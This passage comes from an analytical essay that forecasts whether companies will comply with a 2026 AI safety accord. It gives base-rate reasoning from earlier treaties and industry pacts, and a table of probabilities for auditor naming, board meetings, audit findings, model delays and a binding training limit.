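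Famous successes may also have dealt with easier problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where the parties want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community. A limit on AI looks malign in this sense, but the forecast's steps for revenue and military interest already account for most of that conflict of interests.

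The fame of the sampled agreements does not weaken the estimate for formal steps in the same way. The companies have already signed the Accord, so signed agreements are the right comparison, even though the sample leaves out negotiations that collapsed.

**AI changes faster than any of the earlier products.** A critic could reasonably use a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.75 for pace. Before the correction for fame, this would lower the estimate for the audit accord from 25 to 18 per cent and the estimate for the limit accord from 8 to 5. Auditors can partly keep up by testing more often. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and a certification company, AIUC, that retests AI agents every quarter. Because no earlier case shows how much frequent testing helps, the speed of change is a better reason to widen the ranges than to move the estimates further. Speed matters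 very little for deadlines a few weeks away.

**A pact among firms is unlike a treaty.** Two of the seven cases were such pacts, and one of them succeeded. Laplace's rule gives 2/4, or 50 per cent, for the pacts and 3/7, or 43 per cent, for the other five cases. The difference is too small to change the estimate, especially as the 95 per cent interval for two cases runs from 9 to 91 per cent. The successful pact had a regulator that could close plants, and the step for penalties already accounts for the Accord's lack of such a regulator. Having few members may help a little, since Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than about five countries tended to have larger effects. The difference between pacts and treaties is a stronger objection to applying the treaty review to the Accord than to using the seven cases.

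**Developers may fear their own product.** *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying on the day of the signing that "the technology has very real risks", and the pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes act on such concerns. But the sample already includes a case driven by fear, that of the reactor operators. Some allowance is still fair for the audit accord, since a single worried company can fix or delay its own model. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the estimate from 16 to 22 per cent. A limit also depends on the least worried developer, so its estimate stays at 4 per cent.

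### Five forecasts

These forecasts date from early December 2026. The ranges show how far another informed person could reasonably disagree.

| Event | It counts if | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six signatories name an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Each company, its auditor or the White House has published the auditor's name by that date. The auditor is a separate organisation that the company does not own. | 15% | 5–35% |
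| All six board committees meet by 31 January 2027 | By 28 February, the companies or the White House have confirmed publicly that each committee met in time to review compliance with the Accord. | 40% | 20–65% |
| The public sees a critical audit finding by 31 December 2028 | A published report by an outside assessor working under the Accord states that a safety control at a named signatory was missing, inadequate or not working. | 80% | 60–92% |
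| The Accord delays an important model by 31 December 2028 | A signatory postpones a flagship model by at least 30 days. The company, an official or a court document gives a finding by its Accord auditor, internal team or board committee as a main reason. | 20% | 7–40% |
| A binding limit on training takes effect by 31 December 2030 and holds for five years | A treaty or matching national laws cap training by the leading American and Chinese developers. For five years neither country leaves, suspends or loosens the cap, and no leading developer is shown to have broken it. | 2% | 0.3–6% |

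**Naming auditors.** According to CNA, the companies agreed to "hire" an auditor, which they can do without publishing its name. OpenAI has already named its assessors and connected their work to the Accord. If each of the other five had an independent 65 per cent chance of naming one in time, the chance of all five doing so would be 12 per cent (0.65⁵). The forecast is slightly higher because a joint announcement could cover several companies at once. The chance that all six at least say they have hired an auditor is about 60 per cent. Both forecasts are below the 89 per cent for formal steps because the earlier cases did not require every firm to act within four weeks.

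**Board meetings.** CNA's wording is weaker here too, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committees meet. The meetings are easy to arrange, and the chance that all six take place is about 80 per cent. Public confirmation is less certain. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, will help to run a working group on the Accord, so someone in government could ask the companies whether the meetings took place. The task force's 120 days run from its meeting on 15 October to 12 February 2027, and its report would be a natural place to confirm the meetings. If there were a 50 per cent chance of public confirmation once all six had taken place, the chance of both would be 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

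At least one of OpenAI's four assessors is fairly likely to publish a serious criticism, since all four expect to publish something. If each independently had a 40 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one serious criticism would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.6⁴). The forecast is a little lower because OpenAI could restrict publication for all four, so their chances are not independent. The chance that such a criticism appears before OpenAI has fixed the problem is lower still, perhaps 35 per cent, because companies can usually correct a fault while they review a draft.

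**Delays.** Safety delays are no longer rare, but this forecast counts only those for which the Accord is a stated cause. Suppose each of the five signatories that mainly develop models or use them in their own products, excluding the chip maker Nvidia, has a 25 per cent chance of a safety delay each year, and that somebody publicly attributes one in ten of these delays to the Accord's controls. The chance of an attributed delay is then 2.5 per cent per company per year, and the chance of at least one over two years is about 22 per cent (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The forecast is slightly lower, at 20 per cent, because a company that acts on an auditor's warning may prefer to present the delay as its own decision.

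**A limit on training.** The 4 per cent estimate covers ten years and assumes no serious threat of stricter law. Governments that had adopted a binding limit would be much more willing to regulate than they are now, so the estimate no longer needs to be halved for the lack of a threat, and it rises to about 9 per cent. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, the chance of lasting five years is the square root of the chance of lasting ten, or about 29 per cent. The forecast is rounded down to 25 per cent because every five-year period contains at least one American presidential election, and a new administration can withdraw from a treaty that its predecessor supported. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect on 27 January 2026.

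No major government is planning such a limit, so the chance that one takes effect by the end of 2030 is perhaps 8 per cent. Multiplying this by the 25 per cent estimate, which assumes a limit is in effect, gives 2 per cent for the whole forecast (0.08 × 0.25). A disaster that governments clearly attributed to a frontier model could raise the 8 per cent severalfold within weeks. It would have less effect on the 25 per cent, which also depends on whether inspectors could detect hidden training.
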